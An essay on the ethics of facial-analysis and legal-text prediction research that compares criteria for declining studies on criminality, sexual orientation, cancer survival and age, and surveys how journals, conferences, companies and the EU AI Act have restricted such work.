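In 2019 Huajie Chen and colleagues published a model that predicts prison sentences from Chinese court records. *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (Leins, Lau and Baldwin, 2020) used this work as a test case for deciding what the field of natural language processing should refuse to publish.

They began with a checklist about the data. The paper did not mention ethical review or contact with the defendants. Chen and colleagues had removed first names but left surnames and places, which might identify people from ethnic minorities or thinly populated areas. The labels were judges' decisions, and the paper gave no details about the judges, although studies in other countries have found demographic bias in legal decisions. If a court later overturned a conviction, it would remain in the dataset.

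A careful team could fix most of these faults by consulting an ethics committee, removing more names and correcting the records. Leins and colleagues are more concerned with the model's intended use, which these steps would not change. Chen and colleagues had suggested that judges could use the model to check one another's sentences. Leins and colleagues think it arguable that algorithms should play no part in decisions about human freedom, or about life and death. That objection would apply even if the data were perfect. But it is an objection to using the model in court, and a researcher could train a similar model to look for judges who sentence one ethnic group more harshly, without showing any judge its predictions.

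Tsarapatsanis and Aletras (2021), in *On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text*, defend the paper. They argue that academic freedom creates a presumption in favour of research, which objectors must rebut with evidence that harm is "clear and present" or at least significantly probable. They see no sign that China planned to let algorithms decide cases, and think the dataset added little risk because the court had already published the records. They also object to holding researchers everywhere to the strict privacy standards of the European Union and Australia, and point out that public court records help protect people against secret trials.

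The presumption protects researchers from objections based on imagined dangers, but here Chen and colleagues themselves raised the possibility of use in court. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras concede that they are not experts on China and may have misjudged the risk. Their rule also puts the whole burden of proof on objectors, who usually know less about the model than its developers do. It would be fairer to require researchers to disclose their data, error rates and intended uses, and then require objectors to explain how the harm would occur.

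### Questions without a threshold

*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is a guide for developers based on more than 100 sources and a brainstorming session with 18 experts. Before starting, teams that use it ask whether they need machine learning at all, whether earlier attempts in the same area were unfair, and whether the model could hurt people "regardless of if it fails or succeeds". They also ask why they want the answer to their research question and whether the knowledge is worth the possible consequences.

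A team can ask whether a model could do harm both when it fails and when it succeeds. This works well for models that predict sexual orientation, where either outcome can endanger people. But many useful models could also do harm either way. If a cancer model is wrong, a patient may get the wrong treatment, and if it is accurate, an insurer may use it to refuse cover. The question helps a team find risks, but the answer is not enough to decide whether to stop the research.

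Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they give no explicit guidance on which consequences should make a team change its plans. They assume that people hold different values and that more than one of these may be valid. Their examples are less neutral. Discussing the prison-term paper, they say it is best practice not to pursue a task with foreseeable harm, even if the harm is unintended. Taken literally, that would rule out the cancer model and much other medical research.

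### The Hastings Center's two levels of concern

Geneticists have a similar problem with studies that link genetic differences to characteristics such as income, education and well-being. *Wrestling with Social and Behavioral Genomics* (2023) is the work of 19 scholars, including practitioners and critics of this research. They spent three years on a project run by the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute.

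The Hastings Center's *New Report Makes Recommendations on Controversial Genetics Research* summarises a report that distinguishes two levels of concern. Research of "heightened concern" involves a sensitive characteristic, meaning one that strongly affects social status, belongs to a stereotype that could make a social identity look biological, or is central to a minority's identity. Examples include intelligence, obesity and criminalised behaviour. Scientists may study these, but they must take special care in how they do the research and describe the results. Research of "greatest concern" compares races or ethnic groups, or ancestry groups that people could easily mistake for them, on a sensitive characteristic. The group that wrote the report agreed that nobody should conduct, fund or publish such a comparison without a compelling justification.

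They disagreed about what would count as one. All required a convincing argument that the study's design could produce scientifically valid results, and all seriously doubted that any such comparison could do so today. Some thought validity was enough, because researchers should be free to pursue any valid research. Others would also require the likely benefits to society to outweigh the risks. The Hastings Center's *The Ethical Implications of Social and Behavioral Genomics* lists related disagreements, including how likely these comparisons are to become valid and how useful a prediction is when nobody understands the causes behind it.

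The split makes little practical difference while the comparisons are invalid, since both camps would decline them. It would matter once somebody found a valid method, and facial analysis has already reached that point with sexual orientation. People who disagree about academic freedom can all reject Wu and Zhang's study of criminality because its photographs came from mismatched sources. They cannot settle their differences over sexual orientation by calling the method invalid, because profile pictures do carry some information about it.

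### Four facial tasks compared

The table applies all the criteria to the same four tasks, predicting criminality, sexual orientation, cancer survival time, and age from a face, so that their differences are easier to see. No source assesses all four tasks, so most of the entries are inferences. The genetics criteria apply only by analogy.

| Criteria | Criminality | Sexual orientation | Cancer survival | Age |
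|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantrell and colleagues | Decline by default, if faces add no benefit | Decline by default | Predict by default, after discussion | Predict by default, after discussion |
| Hagendorff | High danger, so restrict publication | High danger, so restrict publication | Lower danger while hospitals control the records | Lower danger, and little left to withhold |
| Leins and colleagues | Object to the data and the intended use | Object to the intended use, and to the data if nobody consented | Accept after ethical review, if doctors still decide | Accept with consent |
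| Smith and colleagues | Decline, as with prison terms | Treat as an example of harm | Weigh harms against benefits | Weigh harms against benefits |
| The Hastings Center's working group | Require a justified label, and a valid design if comparing races | Allow with special care | Apply ordinary standards | Apply ordinary standards |

All five sets of criteria raise problems for research on criminality, though for different reasons. Hagendorff worries about misuse, while the genetics group would ask researchers to justify how they define and measure the trait, which is hard to do for "criminal". On a sensible reading, none of the criteria rules out research on cancer survival or age.

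The sources differ on sexual orientation. Cantrell and colleagues left it out, whereas Hagendorff mainly wants to control what researchers publish. The genetics group's strictest rule covers comparisons between races and ethnic groups but not between gay and straight people, so a valid study of sexual orientation could go ahead with special care.

### An ordered test

These criteria cover different parts of the problem, and a team could combine them by asking five questions in order:

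1. Is the target valid, meaning that the label captures the trait and the data could plausibly reveal it?
2. Can researchers repair the bias in the data or labels?
3. Who would suffer if the model worked?
4. Could people get the benefit in another way?
5. Would declining prevent the harm?

Validity comes first because an invalid model has no predictive benefit to weigh against its harms. If the target is invalid, nobody should build the predictor, though someone may still need to test one that a company already sells. If the bias cannot be corrected, researchers may still be able to use the data to study groups, but they should not use it to score individuals. The questions about suffering and alternatives then address what is at stake, and the last one addresses how much a refusal would achieve.

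On that last question, people usually object that somebody else will do the research anyway. Hagendorff replies that this is not certain, and that restraint can spread because people imitate one another's moral behaviour. Another reply comes from a simple calculation. Suppose a study would do 20 units of expected harm and 10 units of good. If another team would publish the same study with probability q, declining prevents 20(1 − q) units of harm and gives up 10(1 − q) units of good. The harm prevented is twice the good given up for any q below 1, so the value of q does not affect the decision.

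The result changes if the other team would work in secret. Suppose a police force might build the detector without telling anyone, and would do the same 20 units of harm. The published study does good by warning people, which the police would not do. Declining still prevents only 20(1 − q) units of harm, but now gives up all 10 units of good. Publication is better if q is above 50%. Kosinski and Wang assume a situation like this when they defend their study as a warning. Smith and colleagues reject as unsupported the claim that governments were already using such tools, and suggest that the study may have introduced the technique instead of exposing it.

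The four facial tasks get different results on this test. Detecting criminality from faces fails the first question because a conviction is not a bodily trait. Researchers could still test a detector that police were using.

Predicting sexual orientation meets more of the test's criteria. People's own descriptions of themselves are a reasonable label, and models can partly predict those descriptions from profile pictures. But the labels come from people who are open about their orientation, while a persecuting state would mostly be looking for people who hide it. Researchers could not check the model's accuracy on that group without asking its members to reveal their orientation. Gay people would suffer most if the model worked, and they have already received its main benefit, which was a warning. Declining to build a more accurate detector would not stop a determined government, but it would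 leave that government with more work to do. The test therefore counts against building better detectors, but not against testing existing ones.

Predicting cancer survival from photographs meets the validity criterion. The evidence is weak for some ethnic groups, but more photographs could improve it. The benefit to patients is still unproven, and only further research can show whether there is one. A law against misuse by insurers would prevent much of the harm without stopping the research.

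Age has the clearest label, since a birth certificate records it, and developers can measure and reduce a model's errors for each group. An accurate model could still help employers screen out older applicants. But estimating age from a face may be a less intrusive way to keep children off a gambling website than checking identity documents, which also reveal a name and often an address. Rules about use are again more promising than declining the research. Estimating how well someone's body has aged is harder, because no certificate records it and researchers have to compare the estimates with later illness and death.

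### Vagueness, politics and the committee's own values

Critics could say that a test like this is too vague to apply consistently. It relies on judgements about who would suffer and how much, just as Cantrell and colleagues relied on what they could "reasonably foresee". *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* looks for objectionable findings among studies of a shared collection of human DNA, and calls any such assessment "necessarily subjective".

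People can measure how serious this problem is by giving the same proposals to two panels. Suppose each panel rejects 20 proposals out of 100, and only 10 of these are the same. The panels agree on 80 proposals, but they would agree on about 68 if each rejected 20 at random. Each panel accepts half of the proposals that the other rejects. Cantrell and colleagues ran a check of this kind on a technical matter, when two of them independently judged whether earlier surveys had already measured an outcome. They describe no similar check on their ethical judgements. If panels disagreed as often as in this example, their decisions would be a poor basis for binding rules, though the questions might still help a team to think.

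The complaint that such criteria follow current politics is partly true, as Cantrell and colleagues acknowledge. They judged each outcome by the cultural and political circumstances of the United States in 2022 and expect such judgements to change. Taking politics into account is reasonable when it affects the danger, as it does for predictions of sexual orientation. Considering only one country may be too narrow, because a government elsewhere can copy a published method.

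Politics becomes a problem when a panel objects to a study's possible findings but calls this a concern about harm. One safeguard is to ask whether the panel would make the same decision if the proposal were about a different group. If two religions' members face similar dangers, but the panel would refuse a study of one and approve the same study of the other, then danger isn't the reason for the refusal. Reviewing each refusal after a few years would also stop one based on a passing mood from becoming permanent.

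Tsarapatsanis and Aletras raise a related worry about moralism, by which they mean demanding more of researchers than obeying the law and a few basic norms, such as not harming others. They fear that a research community will impose its members' moral goals on everyone. The ordered test mostly avoids this because it concerns validity and harm, and even their minimal ethics forbids harm. They and a cautious panel would still disagree about whether a given risk is large enough to count.

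The choice of committee members matters. Leins and colleagues found the prison-term paper ethically naive, while Tsarapatsanis and Aletras thought it acceptable to conduct and publish the research. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras had both helped to build a model that predicts decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, so they had experience of such work and a stake in it. Another panel might have removed more than two outcomes from the survey study. Cantrell and colleagues kept the darkness of a teenager's skin, which their models predicted fairly well (R² = 0.58), but somebody worried about racial profiling might have left it out.

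No choice of members can remove this influence, but putting validity and repair first limits it, because evidence can show that a committee got those questions wrong. Committees can also declare their interests, let researchers appeal to different people, and publish their reasons, since a researcher told only that a proposal is "unethical" cannot fix it or contest the decision.

### Who should decide

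Researchers understand the methods and can decline a project before anyone has spent money on it, but they are weak at foreseeing harm. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) examines the social impact statements in early versions of 35 papers accepted by a leading machine-learning conference. Some researchers counted benefits to companies and governments as benefits to everyone, and overlooked harm to minorities. Others blamed any danger on future users or used the statement to advertise their work. One team wrote that a failure of its method would not have "any negative ethical or societal consequences". The sample is small and six years old, but researchers still have a career interest in believing their work is safe.

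A profession can correct some of its members' misjudgements. In the 1970s American geneticists held a poll about race, genes and intelligence. *The Cyclical Return of the IQ Controversy* quotes one of them, Justin Frost, who denied that they were trying to settle a scientific question by vote. He argued that the public had a right to know that most geneticists found the evidence unconvincing, because others were using it to influence policy. Such a poll leaves individual scientists free to continue, but professions do not always want to go further. Leins and colleagues doubt that the main association for language processing should act as an ethical gatekeeper or has the resources to do so.

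People whom a study might harm can often see dangers that researchers miss. The genetics project had planned to rely on academics, but a reviewer of its funding proposal asked how it would hear from those "with the most to lose". *Wrestling with Public Input on an Ethical Analysis of Scientific Research* (Martschenko and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project then recruited a board from the public. The organisers looked for people with less money or education than the academics, people from communities that genetic research had harmed, and people with differing views of the research. Forty people applied, 13 attended the first meeting and 11 stayed.

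The board met online five times and commented on the academics' ideas but had no power over them. The organisers promised dialogue instead of consensus. They avoided the usual name, "community advisory board", because they were not treating the members as partners and could not pay them for the time a true advisory board would need. Martschenko and colleagues say they only partly achieved even these modest aims.

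Giving such a board a veto would create other difficulties. Eleven people cannot represent everyone in their group, and whoever recruits them influences the decision. In research on sexual orientation, the people in most danger live in places where joining a board of gay people could lead to arrest. In research on cancer survival, patients have the most to lose from misuse but also the most to gain from better treatment, so consulting them might well lead to more research. Affected people are better placed to describe harms and judge what a benefit is worth to them than to decide whether a classifier is valid.

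Elected bodies have the authority to bind companies and researchers who would ignore both a profession and a community board. Hagendorff proposes a state agency for AI, similar to those for nuclear energy, that would monitor the technology, keep some information secret and educate the public. Leins and colleagues describe a precedent in biology. When the virologist Ron Fouchier found a way to make bird flu spread between ferrets, the Dutch government made him apply for an export licence before he published. It later granted the licence.

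Such control suits a virus better than a method for classifying photographs, which anyone can repeat with common software. Elections also do not protect an unpopular minority from the majority. A parliament that criminalises homosexuality could let its police build a detector and forbid researchers to expose the detector's errors. It is therefore safest for public authorities to restrict the sale and use of systems, and to leave inquiry alone unless the harm is grave and hard to prevent later. Erik Parens, who helped lead the genetics project, takes a similar view of his own field. The Hastings Center quotes him as sympathising with the impulse to ban research on genes and social outcomes, but wanting to "push back against it".

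The work can be divided along the lines of the ordered test. Outside specialists can judge whether the target is valid and the bias repairable. People the system would affect can help identify who would suffer and whether an alternative would serve them equally well. The researchers can then decide whether to go ahead and explain their decision publicly. If they want to continue despite a serious objection, a funder or ethics committee can ask for stronger safeguards. Legislators can decide what anyone may do with the finished system.

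## How researchers, publishers and governments have refused, and with what effect

Researchers, publishers, companies and legislators have all refused some kinds of facial analysis. Most of these refusals stopped a paper or a product, and very few prevented anyone from studying the question.

### The letter against a criminality paper

In early May 2020, Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced software that could supposedly tell from a picture of someone's face whether they were a criminal. In its press release, the university promised 80% accuracy with "no racial bias" and said the software was meant to help police prevent crime. According to VentureBeat's *Letter decrying predictive criminality AI research paper passes 1000 signatures*, the university took the release down after harsh criticism, then reissued it unchanged. It had said in the release that a Springer book series would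 publish the research.

In June the Coalition for Critical Technology wrote an open letter to Springer. The letter had more than 1,000 signatures when VentureBeat reported on it, and iTnews' *Scientists want 'Minority Report' pre-crime face recognition AI stopped* put the number above 1,500. The coalition argued that police and courts treat people of colour more harshly at every stage, which distorts the data. It did not think better data would help, because "the category of 'criminality' itself is racially biased" (quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Heavyweight AI research group says using biometric data to predict criminality*). It also feared that a major publisher would make discredited research look legitimate.

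The coalition wanted Springer to withdraw its offer to publish and explain why, according to Input's *AI experts are sounding the alarm about crime prediction algorithms*. It also asked Springer to condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality, and wanted publishers to reject similar studies.

Springer replied that it had never accepted the paper. The researchers had submitted it to a conference whose proceedings Springer planned to publish. The series editor decided on 16 June to reject it and told the researchers on 22 June. Springer kept the reviews confidential, so the coalition did not get the explanation it had asked for. MIT Technology Review's *AI researchers say scientific publishers help perpetuate racist algorithms* (2020) reported that the signatories would keep pressing their other two demands.

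These dates make it hard to credit the letter with the rejection, which the editor had decided on a week before Springer announced it. The criticism in May may have influenced the reviewers, or they may simply have found the research poor. The letter did draw attention to the paper, and Kitcher worried that banning research makes people suspect the suppressed claim is true. But the university had already advertised the software twice, so its claims would have gone unanswered if critics had stayed silent.

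### Refusal as a way of changing the question

Chelsea Barabas, who co-wrote the letter as a doctoral student at MIT, thinks that refusing a project should lead researchers to a better one. *Refusal in Data Ethics* (Barabas, 2022) describes how this happened to her own team. In 2016 they planned a platform that courts could use to check risk assessment tools for errors and bias. They hoped that better tools would persuade judges to release more people before trial.

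The team asked community organisers to help design the platform, but they refused. They said the tools measured how dangerous defendants supposedly were, when the main problem was judges detaining people far more often than the law allowed. The same court records could show how judges behaved. The team dropped its plan and built a tool that estimated the risk that a given judge would unlawfully detain someone before trial.

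The team was still making predictions from court data, but it had changed what it predicted. The data on the new target was also more complete, because courts record whom they detain, while nobody has a full record of who offends. Deciding which detentions were unlawful still takes legal judgement. Barabas notes that risk scores for defendants have had little effect on judges' decisions, and a score for judges would achieve no more unless somebody with authority over judges acted on it.

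The team also turned down a state official's suggestion that they use court data to study electronic monitoring. James Kilgore, a researcher who campaigns against such monitoring, warned them about a well-known earlier study that had adjusted for 122 characteristics of the people monitored but not for whether they had jobs or housing, or how strict their supervisors were. Barabas and her colleagues feared that their study would hide the harms of monitoring in the same way. That was a good reason to refuse those data, though a researcher with the time and money could have collected the missing facts.

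Barabas argues that research meant to prove harm rarely brings redress, and that asking for more of it can delay action and devalue what the people affected already know. One of her examples is a Harvard project, launched during the Covid-19 pandemic, to test whether having a lawyer at a first court appearance helps people get out of jail. Critics at Harvard Law School objected that research had already shown the benefits of lawyers and that the virus was spreading in crowded jails.

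Her objection is convincing when the answer is known and delay endangers people. It applies less well to commercial facial analysis, because outsiders could not know its error rates until Buolamwini and Gebru measured them. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, found that large audits were highly effective at getting organisations to abandon systems. Many organisations cited Buolamwini and Gebru's audit when they suspended the sale or use of facial recognition. Some of the difference may be because Barabas's examples mostly concern courts and prisons, which have no customers to lose.

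### The architects' rule

Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023) compares Barabas's approach with a rule for architects. In 2020 the American Institute of Architects forbade its members to design execution chambers or places meant for prolonged solitary confinement. The architect Raphael Sperry had started a campaign in 2003, arguing that how well a prison is designed matters less than whether the people inside should be there.

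Opponents of refusal argued that if conscientious architects decline the work, governments may hire others who care less about prisoners. Developers make the same argument when they say that a carefully built risk tool is better than a careless one. Opponents lost the argument over solitary confinement, which UN officials consider a form of torture when prolonged. Making a solitary cell slightly more comfortable does little to reduce the harm.

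The institute's rule covers two kinds of space whose purpose is clear from the plans. It is much narrower than Sperry's argument, which could justify refusing to design prisons at all. A rule against software that scores criminality from faces would be similarly clear. Banning all facial analysis would be more like banning the design of any building with locked doors.

The architects' rule also does not forbid studying execution chambers. A historian may describe them, and an architect may measure what solitary confinement does to people. Studying and building are harder to separate in machine learning, because a study often produces a working classifier. Refusal is also harder to enforce. A prison needs a large budget and professional designers, so a profession's refusal can at least make one more difficult to build, but someone who wants a facial classifier can download the software without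 belonging to any profession.

### What machine-learning conferences may reject

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, so conference rules could govern them as the institute's rule governs architects. Researchers disagree about how strict such rules should be. In 2020, *Nature* surveyed 480 people who worked on facial recognition, computer vision and AI. Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say* reports that some were deeply concerned about ethics while others saw no problem with academic studies. The Living Library's *Facial-recognition research needs an ethical reckoning* describes anger at studies of the faces of Uyghurs, a people whom the Chinese government has detained on a mass scale. Some scientists said that nobody should do such research.

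Current rules mostly call for caution. NeurIPS (2026), one of the field's largest conferences, comes closest to naming forbidden tasks. Under its handbook, surveillance "should not be used to predict gender, race, sexuality, or other protected characteristics". NeurIPS also asks researchers who collect data about real people to get explicit consent or explain why they could not. It can reject a paper that breaks its code of ethics, or revoke the paper's publication status later.

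The scope of the rule on surveillance is somewhat unclear. A model that guesses sexual orientation from security camera footage clearly breaks the rule, but Wang and Kosinski's study used dating profiles that people had posted themselves, so its defenders could say that it was not surveillance. Under a related rule in the code, researchers should not use datasets that their creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise them.

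NeurIPS enforces its ethics rules mildly. According to its call for ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026), they look mainly at papers that the ordinary reviewers have flagged, and suggest ways to reduce the harm. The programme committee decides what to do and rejects papers only for gross violations, which are rare. In past cases it gave the researchers guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. This procedure works better for a paper with a missing consent form than for one whose whole purpose is objectionable, because revision wouldn't change the purpose.

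ECCV (2026), a computer vision conference, addresses the purpose of research more directly. When a harmful application is incidental to a new method, ECCV asks researchers to demonstrate the method on something else, and gives "replacing ethnicity classification with bird classification" as an extreme example. When the application is inseparable from the contribution, as in reconstructing a face from a voice, it asks them to consider whether the scientific and ethical merits outweigh the harms. The organisers expect to reject papers on ethical grounds only in exceptional circumstances.

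Swapping the application is an easy remedy, because it removes a ready-made detector but keeps the general method. It does not stop a reader from swapping the application back. A network that can tell apart two similar species of finch can often learn to tell apart two groups of people, if the reader has labelled photographs of both groups.

Other conferences require less. ICML's *Research Ethics* expects researchers to identify and discuss risks that come directly from their work, but not every speculative misuse. CVPR (2026), another leading vision conference, has no formal policy on harm to society. Its reviewers must not reject a paper only because it doesn't discuss such harm, though they should report glaring ethical violations to the organisers. A team whose paper on ethnicity is rejected by one conference could therefore try another with weaker rules.

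ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, which covers research on language, defines a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. This definition protects researchers from one reviewer's personal morality. It also means a harmful task can become acceptable by becoming common, so the definition would not help critics who think the field's norms are the problem.

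### The Nature journals and their critics

In August 2022 the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* published guidance on research that could harm groups of people, including people who took no part in the study. Editors may decline a paper, or correct or retract a published one, if a substantial risk of harm outweighs its benefits. Content that may qualify includes work premised on the natural superiority of some human group and work that could "reasonably be perceived to undermine" a group's rights and dignity.

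Critics called this censorship. In Quillette (2022), the psychologist Bo Winegard wrote that the journal would now reject articles that might harm vulnerable groups. *Publication emphasizes guidelines are not mandatory*, an article on the conservative American news site The College Fix, describes his hypothetical case in which researchers find that more men than women have extremely high mathematical ability. Winegard asked whether editors would call that finding sexist. The College Fix also complained that the guidance was vague and gave no examples of research it would exclude.

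Springer Nature, which owns the journal, answered that the document was "guidance, and not policy". It said the guidance concerned researchers' assumptions and how they draw conclusions, and that researchers should share their results "no matter what they are" if the research was ethical. On that reading, an editor could publish Winegard's hypothetical finding but object to a paper that assumed women were inferior.

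This answer reduces the danger to unwelcome findings but does not remove it. *New ethics guidance for top science journals*, in The Conversation, notes that the guidance lets editors judge whether harm outweighs benefit, which requires them to consider how people will use the result. Editors who restrict research may mean well, and *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023) attributes such restrictions to a wish to help others. Their forecasts can still be wrong, however, and the experiments on predicted reactions suggest that people tend to expect too much harm.

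For facial analysis, an ordinary rule about consent may matter more. Springer Nature's *Editorial policies* require that people whose biometric data is used in research give explicit consent and understand the research's purpose. If editors treat portraits as biometric data, the rule would exclude a study like Wu and Zhang's, which used photographs from websites and police files, but not a criminality study with willing volunteers. Editors can apply such a rule without predicting how the public will react, and researchers know in advance how to comply.

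Springer Nature also runs a transfer service that recommends its other journals to researchers whose first choice has rejected their paper, on the principle that all sound research should be published somewhere. An editor's refusal may therefore only change where a paper appears, unless other editors share the objection.

### Why journals retract facial analysis papers

Journals have retracted several facial analysis papers, but the stated reason is rarely that the research question was wrong. In June 2026 Wiley retracted a 2022 paper on recognising emotions from faces in criminal investigations. Its notice, *RETRACTION* (2026), reports signs that the publication process was systematically manipulated, which can include irrelevant citations and compromised peer review. A notice from the publisher Hindawi, *Retracted* (2023), gives the same kind of reason for retracting a paper on extracting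 information from students' faces.

Neither notice contains an objection to reading suspects' or students' emotions, so an honest team could still submit a paper on the same subject. The 2022 paper appeared more than two years after the coalition asked publishers to stop supporting facial research on criminality, and it stayed in the literature for nearly four years. It concerned emotions rather than criminal character, so it was not quite the kind of study the coalition had condemned, but it shows that academic interest in using faces to solve crimes continued after one publisher's refusal in 2020.

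Hashemi and Hall gave a reason closer to ethics when they retracted their criminality paper. They had not sought an ethics committee's approval for a study that used people's biometric data. That is an objection to their procedure, and Bowyer and colleagues' objection to the mismatched photographs is a better reason to disbelieve the result. It would apply even to a team that had obtained every approval.

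### Companies that withdrew products

Companies can act faster than journals because they control access to their own software. In the week of 8 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon each said they would end or partly suspend their facial recognition products. MIT Technology Review attributes these decisions to two years of work by researchers and activists.

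In June 2022, Microsoft announced that its Face service would stop estimating people's emotions, gender and age, along with attributes such as hair and makeup. New customers lost access at once, and existing customers had a year to stop using the features. Microsoft said that scientists did not agree on how to define emotions, that the inferences did not carry over well between regions and groups, and that they raised privacy concerns. It kept the capabilities for some accessibility tools, such as Seeing AI, an app that describes surroundings to blind people.

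The reasons for Microsoft's decision also explain the exception. A blind user who hears that a friend seems to be smiling can ask the friend, and a mistake does little harm, whereas a job applicant whom software marks as angry may never find out. But the decision bound only Microsoft. Its customers could look for another supplier, as HireVue's could when that company stopped analysing applicants' faces.

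### What European law prohibits

A law can bind every supplier in a market. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which lists forbidden practices, has applied since February 2025. Its prohibitions on facial inference depend on what the software infers and where people use it:

| Inference from a face | Prohibited | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | At work and in education | Medical and safety uses are allowed |
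| Sexual orientation or sex life, race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, or membership of a trade union | In any setting, when software categorises individuals | Some labelling of lawfully acquired images is allowed, including in law enforcement |
| Risk of committing a crime | When the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits | Software may support a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime |

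Software that scored a man's chance of offending from his face alone would probably fall under the last prohibition. ICML's summary of the Act leaves out the word "solely", which makes the rule sound broader than it is. The Act also forbids building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras, and restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places.

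Gender and age are not among the Act's forbidden categories, so Microsoft withdrew some features that the Act would have let it sell. The Act also allows software that infers people's emotions in shops, but classes it as high-risk. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for such systems until December 2027. It also banned "nudification" apps, which generate fake nude images of people rather than infer traits from images.

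The Act exempts purely scientific research from all these prohibitions. It also exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A university could therefore train an emotion classifier on volunteers in its laboratory, but the exemption would not cover a lecturer who then used it to see which students were bored. ICML makes researchers responsible for complying with the Act "where applicable", but the prohibitions usually will not apply to a purely scientific study.

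*The Fall of an Algorithm* examined 40 cases and found that every relevant law or policy it identified restricted the use of a technology but not its development. Governments have thus mostly ruled out particular systems rather than research questions, which leaves researchers free to test the banned products.

### Where abandoned systems went

Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 algorithms in *The Fall of an Algorithm* by the time of the study, including risk assessments, chatbots and facial recognition systems. This 60% is not a success rate for campaigns, because the researchers chose cases with plenty of public documentation, and campaigns that fail quietly leave less of it. They also counted an algorithm as abandoned if even one of several customers had dropped it.

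Most owners who abandoned an algorithm did so voluntarily, usually after public criticism. Officials in Oregon had been working for four years on a trial of software that predicted child maltreatment when the Associated Press published a story about such tools. They decided to stop two weeks later. Legal action was slower and more expensive. Lawyers in Idaho worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts to get a settlement over an algorithm that had cut disabled people's home care.

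Algorithms in consumer products were abandoned sooner than those that governments used on people who might not know about them. This is discouraging for critics of facial analysis, because people can be photographed without noticing. Some organisations that announced their plans dropped them before anyone was hurt, so requiring public notice might prevent more harm than campaigning against an algorithm already in use.

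Technology abandoned in one place often stayed in use elsewhere. PredPol, which sold crime-prediction software, still had contracts with dozens of American cities after places such as Palo Alto had dropped the software. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using it, the company renamed itself Geolitica. In 2023 another firm, SoundThinking, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property and kept versions of its algorithms. Owners also seldom corrected past decisions. The researchers knew of no case in which a company had reconsidered the job applications that its abandoned software had rejected.

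Prospect counts more than 20 American cities and states that have banned or restricted police use of facial recognition, but some later reversed the decision. These measures still protected residents while they were in force, even if the suppliers found customers elsewhere.

### Refusal when general models can make the same inference

A newer difficulty is that people no longer need a specialised product to judge others from their faces. Audits have found that general AI models readily judge competence and trustworthiness from faces, although no one built them for that purpose. An employer who loses access to an emotion-reading service can upload a video frame to a chatbot and ask how the applicant feels.

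If 1,000 employers use such a service and 600 of them switch to a chatbot when it closes, the withdrawal has stopped the other 400, which benefits their applicants. But the 600 now use a tool that may never have been tested for reading emotions. An auditor could once have examined a single product, but now has to find out how hundreds of employers word their questions to the chatbot.

After a product is withdrawn, employers can still ask a chatbot to do the same job, but a rule about use can address this. The EU prohibits the use of any AI system to infer emotions at work, so an employer who asks a chatbot breaks the same rule as one who buys specialized software. Enforcement is harder with chatbots, because a typed question leaves no contract or sales brochure for an inspector to find.

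Developers of general models can also have their models refuse individual requests, as two companies' image models did when researchers asked them to guess a person's sexual orientation from a photograph. Such refusals block casual misuse by many people, which no single research team could do by declining a project. They are less effective against a police force that can download an open model and retrain it on labelled photographs. Refusing to collect and publish those photographs would still make the retraining harder, because a general model does not supply reliable labels for the people a government wants to find.
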